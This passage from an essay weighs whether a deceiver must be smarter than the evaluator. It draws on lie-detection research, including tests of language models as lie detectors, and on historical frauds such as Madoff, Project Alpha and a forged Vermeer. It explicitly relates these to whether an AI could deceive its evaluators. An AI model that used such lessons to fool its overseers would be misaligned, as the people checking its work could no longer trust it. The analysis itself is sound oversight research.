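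This is the best evidence that exceptional lie detectors exist, and luck is a poor explanation for it, but it comes from only two people out of 234. The officers worked with prisoners, so they may have been good at reading parolees in particular and might have done less well with students talking about their friends.

Bond and DePaulo's estimate is compatible with there being some wizards, but probably fewer than Ekman and O'Sullivan's search implied. If one person in a thousand had a true accuracy of 80% and everyone else had 54%, the standard deviation of true accuracy would be about 0.8 points, which is what Bond and DePaulo found. At one in 400, the rate suggested by Ekman and O'Sullivan's search, it would be 1.3 points. The estimate is certainly not compatible with a large class of skilled professionals spread evenly through the samples.

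Wizards have limited bearing on the necessity claim, because nobody selected them for intelligence or has shown that they are especially intelligent. If two correctional officers can do what hundreds of other people can't, that looks more like a specific skill than general reasoning ability.

### Police officers and high-stakes lies

Vrij takes the objection that laboratory lies are trivial more seriously than Bond and DePaulo do. "People are very good liars when nothing is at stake," he told Science News for its article *Deception Detection*.

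In 2004, Samantha Mann, Vrij and Ray Bull showed 99 police officers in Kent, England, clips of real suspects in police interviews. The officers were right about 65% of the time. O'Sullivan, Frank and colleagues later compared 31 groups of police officers from eight countries and found an average accuracy of about 67% for high-stakes lies and 55% for low-stakes ones. A commentary in The Psychologist described the work with Kent Police as harder and more useful than experiments on students. It also warned that people trying to catch liars often rely on signs of nervousness, which innocent people would also show if they were afraid of not being believed.

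Chance, which is how Bond and DePaulo usually explain high scores, doesn't explain the Kent study's result very well. With 99 officers judging, individual luck largely averages out. The tapes showed only 14 suspects, but if suspects vary in how easy they are to judge about as much as people in laboratory studies do, an unrepresentative choice of 14 would typically shift the average by only a point or two, not by eleven.

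A better reply is that the Kent study had no laypeople judging the same tapes, so we can't tell whether the officers were good or the lies were easy. The lies may well have been easy, because researchers can only use a suspect's lie if they have evidence that it was one, and suspects whose stories were disproved may be worse liars than those who got away with it. High-stakes lies may also give off stronger signals, which would explain the higher scores, and in that case students might do better on them too. Bond and DePaulo's data show no such improvement, but they don't rule it out, because few of their studies had stakes anything like a murder charge.

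Even if the police figures are accurate, the officers misjudged about a third of the statements by suspects facing serious consequences, and few people would suppose that most of those suspects were cleverer than the police.

### Bad judges or weak signals?

Two common explanations for why people are so bad at detecting lies are that they may look for the wrong things, such as shifty eyes, or that liars may give few signs. A more intelligent judge could overcome the first problem by learning what to look for, but not the second.

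When people describe how they spot lies, they name the wrong cues. In a survey covering 58 countries, the belief that liars avoid eye contact was the most common one in 51 of them. But in 2003, Bella DePaulo and colleagues combined 120 studies of 158 possible cues and found that avoiding eye contact, fidgeting and blushing didn't indicate lying. Most of the cues had little or no connection with lying, though liars tended to give fewer details and somewhat less plausible accounts, and to speak in a slightly higher pitch.

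In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested the two explanations against each other using the *lens model*, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study how people make judgments from unreliable evidence. A judge can't see dishonesty directly, only cues such as the amount of detail in a story. The model gives each cue one correlation with actual lying and another with judges' verdicts. Detail, for instance, has a correlation of −0.20 with lying and −0.37 with verdicts of "lie". So judges are right to be suspicious of vague stories, but they rely on vagueness too heavily.

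Combining many cues, one can break a judge's accuracy into three parts that multiply together, plus a remainder for anything the measured cues leave out:

accuracy ≈ (how well cues predict lying) × (how well cues predict verdicts) × (how well the two sets of predictions match)

Accuracy here is the correlation between lies and verdicts of "lie", not the percentage correct. It depends on the strength of the cues multiplied by the match between the cues judges use and those that indicate lying. Using the wrong cues would make the match poor, while weak cues would keep accuracy low even if the match were nearly perfect.

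Hartwig and Bond found a very strong match between the cues that make people seem dishonest and the cues that accompany lying. Across 153 samples, judges' verdicts depended little on eye contact (a correlation of −0.15), despite what people say in surveys, and much more on whether the sender seemed incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49). People's intuitions about lying are apparently better than their explanations of them. Hartwig and Bond conclude that people rarely rely on the wrong cues and that the main problem is that the cues themselves are weak.

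The cues to lying are weak. A judge who could measure the amount of detail in a statement perfectly, and used no other cue, would be right about 58% of the time when half the statements are lies. Facial cues seem even weaker. Bond and DePaulo report that judges who saw only a speaker's face did no better than chance, while judges who read a transcript did about as well as those who saw and heard everything.

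Bond and DePaulo think people overestimate how much behaviour reveals lies because they imagine liars as tormented by guilt. Most liars can justify their lies to themselves and feel fairly comfortable.

Under the lens model, some errors are still the judges' own, because they don't apply cues with perfect consistency. A statistical formula that combined several cues well could do better, though one meta-analysis puts the best it could achieve at about 68% accuracy. A smarter or more careful judge might therefore improve on 54%, perhaps by quite a lot, but would still be wrong about a third of the time.

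### Machines as judges of human lies

If human judges were the main problem, computers should detect lies far better than people do, because they don't get tired, they apply the same rule every time, and they can learn from thousands of examples.

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 years of attempts to detect lies from the words people use. It estimates that the 3,653 programs it covers have an average accuracy of 74.4% when half of the statements are lies. If the programs do equally well on lies and truths, that is a d-prime of about 1.3, compared with roughly 0.2 for human judges. This shows that written words contain more information about lying than people usually extract from them.

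Much of the improvement may not be real, however. Researchers had clear, verifiable knowledge of who was lying in only about 12% of the reports, and they tested fewer than a quarter of the programs on data from a separate source. About a quarter of the reports used a collection of hotel reviews, with genuine ones from TripAdvisor and fake ones written by paid online workers. A program could do well on these by learning how paid workers write, without learning anything about lying. Some programs that did well on one kind of lie did no better than chance on another. For offline experiments, the most similar to the studies of human judges, Loconte and colleagues' estimate is only 62%, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 76%.

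More powerful programs were hardly more accurate. Representing text with modern learned methods instead of word counts and similar simple features raised accuracy by about 1.5 points. Large language models did slightly worse than much simpler statistical methods, though researchers mostly asked them for a verdict without training them for the task. Trained human coders who score statements against a checklist reach about 70%. Because such different methods reach similar accuracy, Loconte and colleagues suspect a ceiling at around 70–75%.

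It is too early to call this a limit on what any judge could do. If researchers have mislabelled some of the statements, even a perfect lie detector would score below 100%, so the data may account for part of the ceiling. The review also covers only work found by March 2025, and AI has improved greatly since. Markowitz and Levine tested some newer language models in 2026 and got the 54.6% average described earlier. One of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was significantly more accurate than the other three, which fits the advantage claim, but it was also the most likely to judge people honest. None of this work used the strongest models of late 2026.

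An earlier set of experiments shows how misleading a high detection rate can be. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (2025), Markowitz and Levine had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judge recordings of people in 12 studies, often with the model playing a particular character. In one study, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*, the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, because it judged most speakers to be lying. Its d-prime works out at about 0.21, almost the same as the figure for people in Bond and DePaulo's data, though its bias was very different from theirs.

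That bias changed with the situation. The model tended to judge people's denials of cheating in a game as lies, but it judged about 72% of statements people made about their friends as true, and its accuracy was highest there, at 57.7%. On a set of interviews where human judges score over 70%, its accuracy fell to 15.9% when most of the interviewees were honest, as they would be in real life. Telling the model to act as an FBI agent rather than an undergraduate made no meaningful difference.

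### What this means for the necessity claim

Judges' real detection rates for lies seem to vary much less than they would if the necessity claim were strictly true of these experiments, so that a lie could succeed only if the liar was more intelligent than the judge. A judge more intelligent than 90% of the senders would then catch at least 90% of their lies. Since judges on average catch only 47% of lies, the more intelligent liars would have to succeed nearly every time, and a judge more intelligent than only 10% of the senders would catch little more than 10%. The standard deviation of judges' real detection rates would be nearly 30 percentage points. Bond and DePaulo's estimates imply a standard deviation of about five points, nearly all of it because some judges are more suspicious of everyone.

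Even if many of the judges' verdicts are guesses, an evaluator who can only guess isn't much protection. The claim would be reassuring only if more intelligent evaluators could recognise lies, rather than just being unsure about them.

These experiments don't refute the claim that intelligence is an advantage, and there is reason to expect it to matter more outside them. Judges can use extra intelligence to choose what to ask or which part of a story to check, but they can't do much with it when they have only a short recording.

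## What does help people catch liars?

People do far better than 54% when they can compare a statement with something else, such as a photograph or another witness's account. Well-chosen questions can also make liars contradict themselves or confess. Most of this depends more on information and method than on how clever the judge is.

### How real lies come to light

In 2002, Park, Levine and colleagues asked college students to remember a lie they had discovered and explain how they found out. Only 2.4% had relied on the liar's behaviour alone. Students also mentioned physical evidence, other people's accounts, confessions, and contradictions with something they already knew. Across four studies of this kind, 82% of the clues people mentioned were of these types and only 17% were behaviour, according to Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*.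 A survey by Sánchez and Masip (2020) did not show the same pattern.

In one repeat of Park's survey, the answers depended heavily on whether students were asked about a lie they had discovered or one they had suspected. Only 1 of the 75 who described a discovered lie credited behaviour, compared with 36 of the 83 who described a suspected one. So an odd pause or a blush may prompt people to look for the evidence that later shows whether someone lied. But nobody checked whether the suspected lies were lies, and people may be just as suspicious of many true statements.

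Sánchez and colleagues had 25 students fill in a survey every time they caught someone lying to them over ten weeks, so that the results would rely less on old memories. The students reported 67 lies, or about one per student every four weeks. They hadn't suspected anything in 61% of cases. In the researchers' example, a man's girlfriend says she has to study all weekend, and he later sees a picture of her at a party. Of the clues that exposed these unsuspected lies, 83% had nothing to do with the liar's behaviour. Students who did suspect a lie often watched how the person behaved as well as looking for facts, but 14 of the 19 methods they called most useful involved facts. Overall, the students caught only 43% of the 67 lies within ten minutes.

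All of these surveys leave out lies that were never discovered, so they show how people find out about lies but not how often. A lie that leaves no evidence and has no witnesses probably won't appear in anyone's answers.

### Facts about the situation

Experiments can measure how much background facts help, because the researchers know which statements are lies. Sánchez and colleagues cite eight experiments from 2010 by J. Pete Blair, Levine and Allison Shaw. Judges who had only behaviour to go on were right 57% of the time, while those who also knew relevant facts about the situation were right 75% of the time.

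In a 2013 experiment by Charles Bond and colleagues, judges were better at telling lies from truths when they knew whether each person had an incentive to lie or to tell the truth. Judges who could see the people but didn't know their incentives were 51% accurate, while those who also knew the incentives were 76% accurate. Judges who knew the incentives but never saw the people were 97% accurate, so among judges who knew the incentives, seeing the people lowered accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

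Incentives must have predicted lying almost perfectly in this experiment, which is unusual. Many people who would profit from a lie tell the truth anyway, so an evaluator who called them all liars would often be wrong. Still, the judges who saw the senders could have been right almost every time by judging from incentives, and they often went by how a sender looked or behaved instead. Judging from incentives takes little intelligence, but even a brilliant judge couldn't have done it without knowing what the incentives were.

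### Questions that help and questions that mislead

Asking questions isn't enough. Levine reports that seeing someone questioned makes people more likely to believe them, and even experienced interrogators may gain little from choosing their own questions. Maria Hartwig and colleagues tested 30 criminal investigators with an average of 22 years in the police. Each questioned a student who either had or hadn't taken part in a staged drug deal, using a case file and any questions they liked, and also watched a recording of a colleague's interrogation. The investigators were right 57% of the time in both roles. With only 30 verdicts in each role, this result is consistent with either guessing or modest skill.

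The interviewer's choice of questions matters a great deal. Levine's laboratory has studied this with a trivia game, described in the National Communication Association's *To Catch a Liar* (2009). A participant and a partner try to answer ten very hard questions for cash. Partway through, the experimenter leaves the room to deal with an emergency, and the answers are in a folder within easy reach. The partner, who secretly works for the researchers, suggests cheating. Participants decide for themselves whether to cheat and whether to lie about it, and the researchers know what happened.

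An interviewer then asked whether anyone had cheated. When the interviewer followed with "Why should I believe you?", viewers were right 50% of the time or less, because honest players often had no good answer and looked guilty. When the interviewer instead asked what the player's partner would say, accuracy rose to 70%. Honest players know what their partner will say, but cheaters have to guess whether theirs will confess.

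Levine, Blair and Clare (2014), in *Diagnostic Utility*, found that accuracy ranged from 32% to 73% depending on which set of questions was asked. Reversing every verdict in the 32% case would have raised accuracy to 68%. In two of the experiments, the questions misled federal investigators but not students, presumably because the investigators' experience led them to read too much into the answers.

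### Interviewers who get confessions

Expert interrogators who questioned players of the trivia game achieved the highest accuracy in this research. In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), one expert interviewed 33 students and judged all of them correctly. Five other experts then conducted 89 interviews and were right 97.8% of the time about whether cheating had occurred.

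Jarrett (2014), in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, describes how the first expert worked. In interviews of about four minutes, he asked students how they knew the answers they had got right, how someone might go about cheating and what their partner would say. He warned them that cheating to sabotage the study would lead to an investigation, but said that cheating for the money wouldn't be so bad. Only four of the 33 had cheated, and all four confessed. (Someone who called every student honest would have been right 88% of the time.)

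The later experiment is a better test, because cheating had occurred in 40 of the 89 games. The five experts, all US federal agents, obtained confessions in 34 of those 40 cases, and nobody confessed falsely. Counting every confession as cheating and believing everyone else would have given the right verdict in 83 of the 89 interviews, or 93%. The experts were right in 87, so their own judgment added only about four correct verdicts. Students who watched a sample of the recordings were 93.6% accurate, so the experts' skill seems to have been in drawing out information rather than in reading people.

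Vrij, Meissner and Kassin (2015) criticised these experiments in *Problems in expert deception detection and the risk of false confessions*. According to Levine and Blair (2018), in *Accurate expert deception detection*, the critics argued that the task was so easy that anyone could have done it perfectly. Levine and Blair reply that high accuracy is possible when an interviewer can seek an honest confession and the answers can be informative, and that these conditions are common outside the laboratory.

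The interviews were probably easy to judge once they were over, but getting 34 of 40 cheaters to confess seems to have been hard, since only about a third confessed in Levine's earlier interviews. The comparison is rough because nobody randomly assigned players to experts or ordinary interviewers, and there were only six experts.

Confessions are also less trustworthy when more is at stake. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) cite a finding that 20–25% of DNA exonerations involved a full or partial confession. Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025) review the interrogation tactics that lead innocent people to confess. The method is also limited because a determined liar can refuse to confess.

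### Holding back the evidence

Another method, the strategic use of evidence, works without a confession. An interviewer who knows something incriminating doesn't mention it until the suspect has committed to a story.

Suppose a witness saw the suspect's car near the scene of a crime. The interviewer plans the questions in advance and starts by asking for a full account of the day, without mentioning the car. Guilty suspects tend to leave out anything that might connect them to the crime. The interviewer then asks whether the suspect owns a car, what it looks like, whether they used it that day and where they drove. An innocent suspect has little reason to hide having driven near the scene, but a guilty one may deny it. The interviewer reveals what the witness saw only after these questions, then compares it with the suspect's answers.

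If the interviewer reveals the evidence at the start, a guilty suspect can invent a story that fits. Hartwig and colleagues tested the effect of timing with 64 students, some of whom stole money from a briefcase in a shop. The others visited the same shop and had an innocent reason to touch the briefcase, so the fingerprints and witness statements were the same for both groups. Another 128 students watched the interviews. They were right 42% of the time when the interviewer revealed the evidence early and 61% when it came at the end.

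In 2006, Hartwig and colleagues published a test of the full method with 82 police trainees, who each interviewed one student about a similar staged theft. Half the trainees first had about three hours of training in the method. They were 85.4% accurate, while the untrained half were 56.1% accurate. The trained group correctly judged 18 of 21 liars and 17 of 20 truth-tellers, which gives a d-prime of about 2.1. The untrained group's d-prime was about 0.3, close to the usual result for people watching recordings. Because the trained group did only 41 interviews, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 93%.

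Three hours of training can't have made the trainees more intelligent. Both groups had the same case file, but the trained group knew how to use it. About 42% of the liars who faced a trained interviewer thought they had been believed, but only 14% had. The same liars would probably have done much better against the same trainees a day earlier, which is a problem for any simple link between intelligence and deception. More intelligent interviewers might still plan better questions, but the experiment didn't test that.

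Later results are less impressive. In another experiment, five police officers each interviewed 30 people who had played either a terrorist or a builder in a computer game, using each of three methods on ten of them. When the officers held all the evidence back until the end, they correctly judged 54% of liars and 42% of truth-tellers, which is no better than guessing. When they revealed it piece by piece during the interview, they correctly judged 67% of liars and 74% of truth-tellers. The difference in accuracy between the methods was much the same for members of the public who watched the recordings.

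*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) reports that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more often when interviewers reveal it late or gradually than when they reveal it early, but notes that small studies may have exaggerated some of the effects. Contradictions only help if the interviewer notices them, so this finding doesn't show that 85% accuracy is typical. *Scientific Interrogation* (2025) still cites the 85.4% figure to support the method.

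Holding evidence back may at least do little harm. In *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength on information inconsistencies* (2024), the timing of disclosure made no difference to rapport or to how much new information suspects gave.

Researchers at the University of Gothenburg now recommend a gradual version. According to BBC Science Focus' *How to actually catch a liar*, interviewers confront suspects with one contradiction at a time, without accusing them of lying, and see whether they change their story. Honest people can also correct their stories, especially if the events happened long ago, and false memories are often very hard to tell from lies.

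All of these methods work only if the interviewer has some independent evidence and the liar doesn't know what it is. Otherwise, the interviewer can only judge the story by itself.

### Training and better cues

Most training teaches people to judge the statement itself, and it helps only a little. A meta-analysis of 30 studies with control groups found that training raised accuracy by about 0.33 standard deviations. In a typical experiment, that would raise accuracy from 54% to roughly 58%. Teaching people what liars say helped more than teaching them about body language or giving them feedback on past verdicts.

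In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, training made people better at recognising lies (0.42 standard deviations) but barely better at recognising truths (0.06). People who were instead taught signs of honesty improved only at recognising truths. So training seems to help mainly with the kind of statement it teaches people to look for.

Bad lessons can make people worse at judging who is lying. Levine's laboratory showed some people an episode of *Lie to Me*, a television drama about a psychologist who solves crimes by reading body language. According to the National Communication Association, they caught no more lies than people who hadn't seen it, and they mistook honest people for liars more often.

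Knowing the right cues doesn't necessarily help either. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, asked 246 people how 17 features of speech relate to lying, then had each person judge eight statements. People with more accurate beliefs rated true statements as slightly more credible (a correlation of 0.14), but they didn't rate lies any more accurately (0.01).

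The most promising verbal cue is how much detail someone gives. In a survey of 50 experts reported by BBC Science Focus, 72% agreed that liars give fewer details than truth-tellers. But interviewers complain that they can't count details while someone is talking, and that no fixed number separates liars from honest people, since some people talk more than others.

In *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity*, Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021) therefore looked for features that are easier to notice. The best was complications, such as failing to spot a friend at first because he was waiting at a different entrance. Truth-tellers mentioned more of them than liars did, by 0.51 to 0.62 standard deviations. If half the speakers were lying, a judge who used only this cue and already knew the best cut-off would be right about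 60–62% of the time.

In 2023, Bruno Verschuere and colleagues tested the simpler rule of judging a statement only by how detailed it is. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) lists this rule among several methods that can bring people to around 70% accuracy. Anyone can learn the rule in a minute, but a liar who knows it can add details.

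People may detect lies better with a record of how a particular person lies. BBC Science Focus describes a 2022 study in which Sophie van der Zee and colleagues used fact-checked tweets by Donald Trump to build a model of his language. The model predicted whether his tweets were untrue with 74% accuracy. This method requires many fact-checked statements by the same person, which hardly anyone has for a colleague or a suspect.

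### What people do with an algorithm's verdict

A computer program that judges statements better than people do doesn't necessarily help them catch liars if they can overrule it. In a 2021 study by Bennett Kleinberg and Verschuere, a program was 69% accurate by itself, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could adjust or overrule its verdicts.

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, tested whether people would even want such a program's help. They paid people to write true and false statements about their weekend plans and trained a language model to tell them apart. It was right 66.9% of the time. Then 2,040 other people each judged one statement, with a bonus of 50p for a correct answer. They knew that half the statements were false, and that accusing a writer could cost the writer a bonus.

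Judges without the program called only 19% of statements lies and were right 46% of the time overall. When judges could buy the program's verdict for 5p, only 31% did. Following the verdict would have added about 10p to a judge's expected winnings, so it was worth buying on average, but judges had to work out for themselves how reliable the program was. Most of those who bought a verdict followed it. When the program called a statement a lie, buyers were also more willing to make the accusation than judges who received the verdict without asking.

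Reluctance to accuse people makes more sense outside the experiment. The program caught 81% of lies but also flagged 47% of true statements as lies. If only 5% of statements were lies, just 8% of its flags would be correct.

People sometimes reject a lie-detection program's verdicts even when they have good reason to trust it. Loconte and colleagues showed 373 people statements about events such as car accidents and missed deadlines, together with verdicts from a fictitious AI system. The system was right 54% of the time for some participants and 89% for others. People followed the more accurate system more often. But the more confident a verdict was, the further they departed from it, especially when the verdict was that someone was lying. Their changes either made the system's results worse or made no difference. They departed from the verdicts partly because they overestimated their own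 ability to spot lies. Loconte and colleagues suggest that truth bias and the social consequences of calling someone a liar also played a part.

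## How have con artists and hoaxers fooled experts?

Outside facts expose more lies than a liar's behaviour does, but someone has to look for those facts. Experts sometimes don't look, even when it is their job and other people have warned them. A financial fraud, a hoax on a laboratory, a forged painting and a nonsense lecture show how this can happen. Some of these cases are much stronger evidence than others against the claim that an AI must be smarter than its evaluators to deceive them.

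### Bernard Madoff and the regulators

Madoff ran a well-known Wall Street firm that bought and sold shares for other traders. He also managed money for investors. He said he used a fairly ordinary strategy that combined shares in large American companies with options contracts that limited both gains and losses. In fact he was running a Ponzi scheme. When investors withdrew money, he paid them with money that other investors had put in, and he made up the trades on investors' statements.

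The US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), carried out three examinations and two investigations related to Madoff's business without discovering the fraud. Its Inspector General later searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people to find out why. According to *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009), the SEC received six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008. One, which arrived in three versions, eventually listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". SEC examiners also found warnings in emails at an investment firm. Its staff had worked out from public information that Madoff couldn't be trading the options he claimed, because the exchange didn't handle enough of them and he could hardly have found anyone to take the other side of private trades that large.

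The SEC could have exposed Madoff's fraud by asking someone else whether his trades had happened, without noticing anything odd in his manner. It came close to doing so. In 1992 its staff wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which keeps track of the shares that financial firms hold, but they got the records from Madoff instead. Examiners later drafted a letter asking the brokers' own regulatory body for his trading data, but never sent it because they decided the data would take too long to review. In 2005 another team asked a bank that Madoff had named, and the bank replied that his account showed no recent transactions. The official in charge didn't think this needed following up. During the last investigation, staff learned that Madoff had no options positions on a date they had asked about, and they didn't follow that up either.

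ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades* reports that Madoff thought it was "game over" when he gave the SEC his account number at the depository, but nobody called the depository to check his trades.

After Bernard Madoff confessed, the SEC Inspector General's consultants compared his paperwork with the depository's records, a check the examiners had skipped. The Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) gives the result for 26 January 2005. Madoff's paperwork for a single client fund showed 35,682,300 shares in 14 large companies. The depository's records showed that his firm held 90,200 shares in those companies, about one four-hundredth as many, and most of these probably belonged to the other side of his business.

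The examiners missed this partly because both teams concentrated on a different offence, front-running, in which a broker who knows that a customer is about to place a large order trades first for someone else's benefit. The New York team decided that Madoff wasn't doing this, which left it with no explanation for his returns. One examiner called the timing of his trades "excellent" and guessed that he had good information about orders in Europe. Madoff also told the team that he had no advisory clients, then that he had four, then "closer to 15". The examiners noticed contradictions like these but mostly asked Madoff about them and accepted his answers. They also feared a lawsuit if they contacted his client funds and the funds withdrew their money.

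This case is poor evidence that a less able deceiver can win. Madoff had worked in the markets for decades, whereas the SEC's teams were relatively inexperienced and didn't understand how he settled his trades. If anything, the case fits the advantage claim, at least for expertise. Several private firms considered the same warning signs and concluded that investing with him would be unwise, even though they had no power to demand records. They probably understood options better than the examiners did. But they also had an easier decision, because an investor can decline to invest on suspicion alone, while a regulator needs proof. Nobody knows how many honest funds the same firms turned down.

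Still, Madoff's expertise would have helped him little if examiners had checked the depository's records. His scheme survived because they kept talking to him instead, and his expertise helped him in those conversations.

### Project Alpha

In 1979 James McDonnell, the head of an aircraft company, gave Washington University in St. Louis $500,000 for a laboratory to study psychic phenomena. Peter Phillips, a physicist, became its director, and his staff looked for people who could bend metal with their minds. The conjuror James Randi arranged for two teenage magicians, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, to volunteer. They did everything by trickery.

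Randi described the hoax in *The Project Alpha Experiment*, published in Skeptical Inquirer in 1983. Before the tests began, he sent Phillips a list of 11 precautions and offered to help for free. The precautions included testing one object at a time, marking it permanently, and not letting the volunteers change the procedure. In one early test, the teenagers said that the paper tags tied to several spoons were in the way, took them off, and swapped some of them when putting them back. The staff then compared the swapped spoons with earlier measurements of different spoons, so the metal seemed to have bent. Testing one spoon at a time or marking each one permanently would have prevented this.

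Some of the tricks were even simpler. In a review of *The Project Alpha Papers*, Krippner (2016) writes that the two got into the laboratory at night through an open window and arranged "psychic" effects for the staff to find in the morning. Phillips heard the correct explanation, that some young rascals had come in through the window, but he didn't pass it on to his staff because he couldn't see why the two would want to play tricks.

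The Skeptic's Dictionary's *Project Alpha* says that the teenagers fooled the scientists for four years and in more than 160 hours of experiments. But Phillips (2015), giving the laboratory's side in *The Project Alpha Papers*, admits only that they fooled it early on. He showed a videotape of their supposed powers at a parapsychology conference in August 1981, told the audience that he wasn't claiming they were genuine, and asked how to improve the experiments. The laboratory then introduced strict controls, and the effects disappeared. It stopped working with the teenagers in 1982, months before Randi revealed the hoax. Krippner counts 13 sessions, over three visits, in which they had been free to cheat.

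Phillips also had a reason to start with loose controls, since strict conditions might hide a rare ability, if one existed, before anyone had worked out how to study it. He could quote a letter in which Randi recommended starting loosely and tightening the controls later. According to Randi, Phillips ignored his warnings until the conference, where Randi's tape showed similar effects produced by trickery. By both accounts, the results vanished once the laboratory took Randi's advice.

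According to Randi, he had told the teenagers to admit everything if anyone asked them directly whether they were magicians working for him, so one question could have exposed the hoax. When Krippner and another researcher, William Braud, visited in early 1982, Braud saw one of the teenagers playing with what looked like invisible thread, and both visitors suspected that Randi had sent the teenagers. They raised the possibility with them but didn't ask directly. When they told the staff about their doubts, one staff member replied that some people in the past had cheated and also had real powers, so for that person even catching the teenagers cheating wouldn't have settled the matter.

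Of the four cases, this is probably the best evidence against the necessity claim. The teenagers probably succeeded because they were much better at conjuring, not because they were more intelligent than everyone in a university laboratory. A physicist's training doesn't help much here, because physicists don't normally have to check whether someone has swapped the labels on their metal samples. A defender of the claim can reply that Randi planned the hoax and was as intelligent as anyone in the laboratory. That is a fair objection, but Randi wasn't in the room, and thinking of swapping two tags doesn't take exceptional intelligence.

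The defender could argue more convincingly that the staff weren't really checking for deception in the early sessions. They had a written warning that fraud was possible and a list of ways to prevent it, but hadn't yet put the list into effect. The later sessions don't show how well strict controls work against someone determined to beat them, either. Phillips says no fraud took place in those sessions, which may mean the two stopped trying.

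### The false Vermeer

In 1937 a forged Vermeer by Han van Meegeren, a Dutch artist whose own work critics had dismissed, fooled the art historian Abraham Bredius. Bredius was 83 and had spent much of his life studying Johannes Vermeer. According to the art-history website Essential Vermeer, a lawyer who claimed to represent a Dutch family estate brought him the large painting of Christ and his disciples at Emmaus. Bredius soon praised it in the Burlington Magazine as a newly discovered Vermeer, and perhaps the greatest of them. The Boymans Museum in Rotterdam bought it.

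Van Meegeren had prepared the painting to pass both a chemical test and the judgment of scholars. Oil paint takes decades to harden fully, so experts could expose a recent painting by checking whether alcohol dissolved the paint. Van Meegeren mixed his pigments with a synthetic resin, painted on a genuine seventeenth-century canvas, and baked the picture until the surface was hard. He also studied what scholars hoped to find. Only about three dozen Vermeers survive and hardly any show religious subjects, but some art historians suspected that Vermeer had learned from Italian painting when he was young. The art dealer Simon Dickinson explains that van Meegeren borrowed his composition from Caravaggio's version of the scene to fit this idea. Bredius and others could then treat the painting as evidence for what they already suspected.

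Simon Dickinson reports that the picture passed X-ray and pigment tests at the time. CODART's *New facts on forged Vermeer painting* reports that a much later analysis found pigments that artists didn't have until long after Vermeer's death. The tests of the 1930s weren't sensitive or thorough enough to find them. The more obvious omission was the failure to check the painting's history. A buyer who insisted on meeting the family, or on seeing some record of the picture from before 1937, would have had trouble, because van Meegeren had invented the story.

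Some experts did recognize the forgery. Two employees of Joseph Duveen, the leading dealer in old masters, looked at the painting in Paris that autumn and cabled New York that it was "a rotten fake". They may have been better judges of paintings than Bredius, or had less reason to want a new Vermeer. They were also deciding whether to commit a great deal of money, as were the firms that declined to invest with Madoff.

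Van Meegeren's deception ended for an unrelated reason. He had sold another of his "Vermeers" to the Nazi leader Hermann Göring, and after the war the Dutch authorities arrested him for selling a national treasure to the enemy. According to Brewminate's *Perfect Forgery*, he faced a possible death sentence and confessed that he had painted it himself. People were so sure the paintings were genuine that he had to paint a new one in front of witnesses to convince them otherwise. Chemists then found the resin. A court sentenced him to a year in prison for forgery, but he died before serving it.

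Nobody can say whether van Meegeren or Bredius was more intelligent. Van Meegeren was much the better painter, and Bredius knew far more about Dutch art. But Bredius had published his opinions for half a century, so van Meegeren could read what an expert looked for in a Vermeer and then supply it, while Bredius didn't know he had an opponent. This gave van Meegeren the same advantage as a suspect who hears the evidence before giving an account.

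### The Dr. Fox lecture

For *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired a professional actor to pose as an expert. They wanted to know whether an impressive enough lecture with no real content could make experienced learners feel that they had learned something. They called the actor Dr. Myron Fox and gave him an invented biography and a subject he knew nothing about, the use of mathematical game theory in training doctors. They started from a magazine article for general readers and coached him to fill the talk with double talk, contradictions and irrelevant jokes.

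Armstrong (1980) describes the 55 people who heard Fox's talk as highly educated social workers, psychologists, psychiatrists, educators and administrators. One group heard him live and the other two watched a recording. On a questionnaire afterwards, most said the talk was clear and stimulating, and none realised that it was nonsense. One person reported having read Fox's publications.

The actor knew less about the subject than he appeared to, and he may well have been less intelligent than many of his listeners. But the listeners were experts in fields other than game theory. He also had help from three academics, who chose the topic, wrote his biography and rehearsed him. They knew this kind of audience well because they belonged to it. A mathematician in the room could probably have exposed him with one question. Nobody caught him during the discussion after the talk, and the deception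 ended only when the researchers explained it.

The study also had no comparison group that heard a sensible lecture from the same actor, so the ratings don't show how much the audience's opinion depended on his manner. The questionnaire asked people whether Fox was interesting and well organised, not whether they had learned anything. People may also tick favourable answers out of politeness, especially about a guest speaker.

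Much later, Peer and Babad repeated the study with the original video in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*. Their students also rated the lecture highly, but when asked directly how much they had learned, they didn't claim to have learned much, only to have enjoyed it. This removes most of the support for the original claim that a good performer can seduce people into thinking they are learning. It matters less for whether Fox deceived anyone, because people can learn nothing from a lecture and still believe that the lecturer knows his subject.

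Armstrong's own experiment is better evidence that experts can mistake obscurity for competence in their own field. He took passages from management journals, made them easier or harder to read without changing their content, and asked 32 management professors to rate the research. They rated it as more competent when the passages were harder to read. But he was testing only for a small bias in ratings, not whether professors would accept complete nonsense.

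### Fraud victims who know the subject

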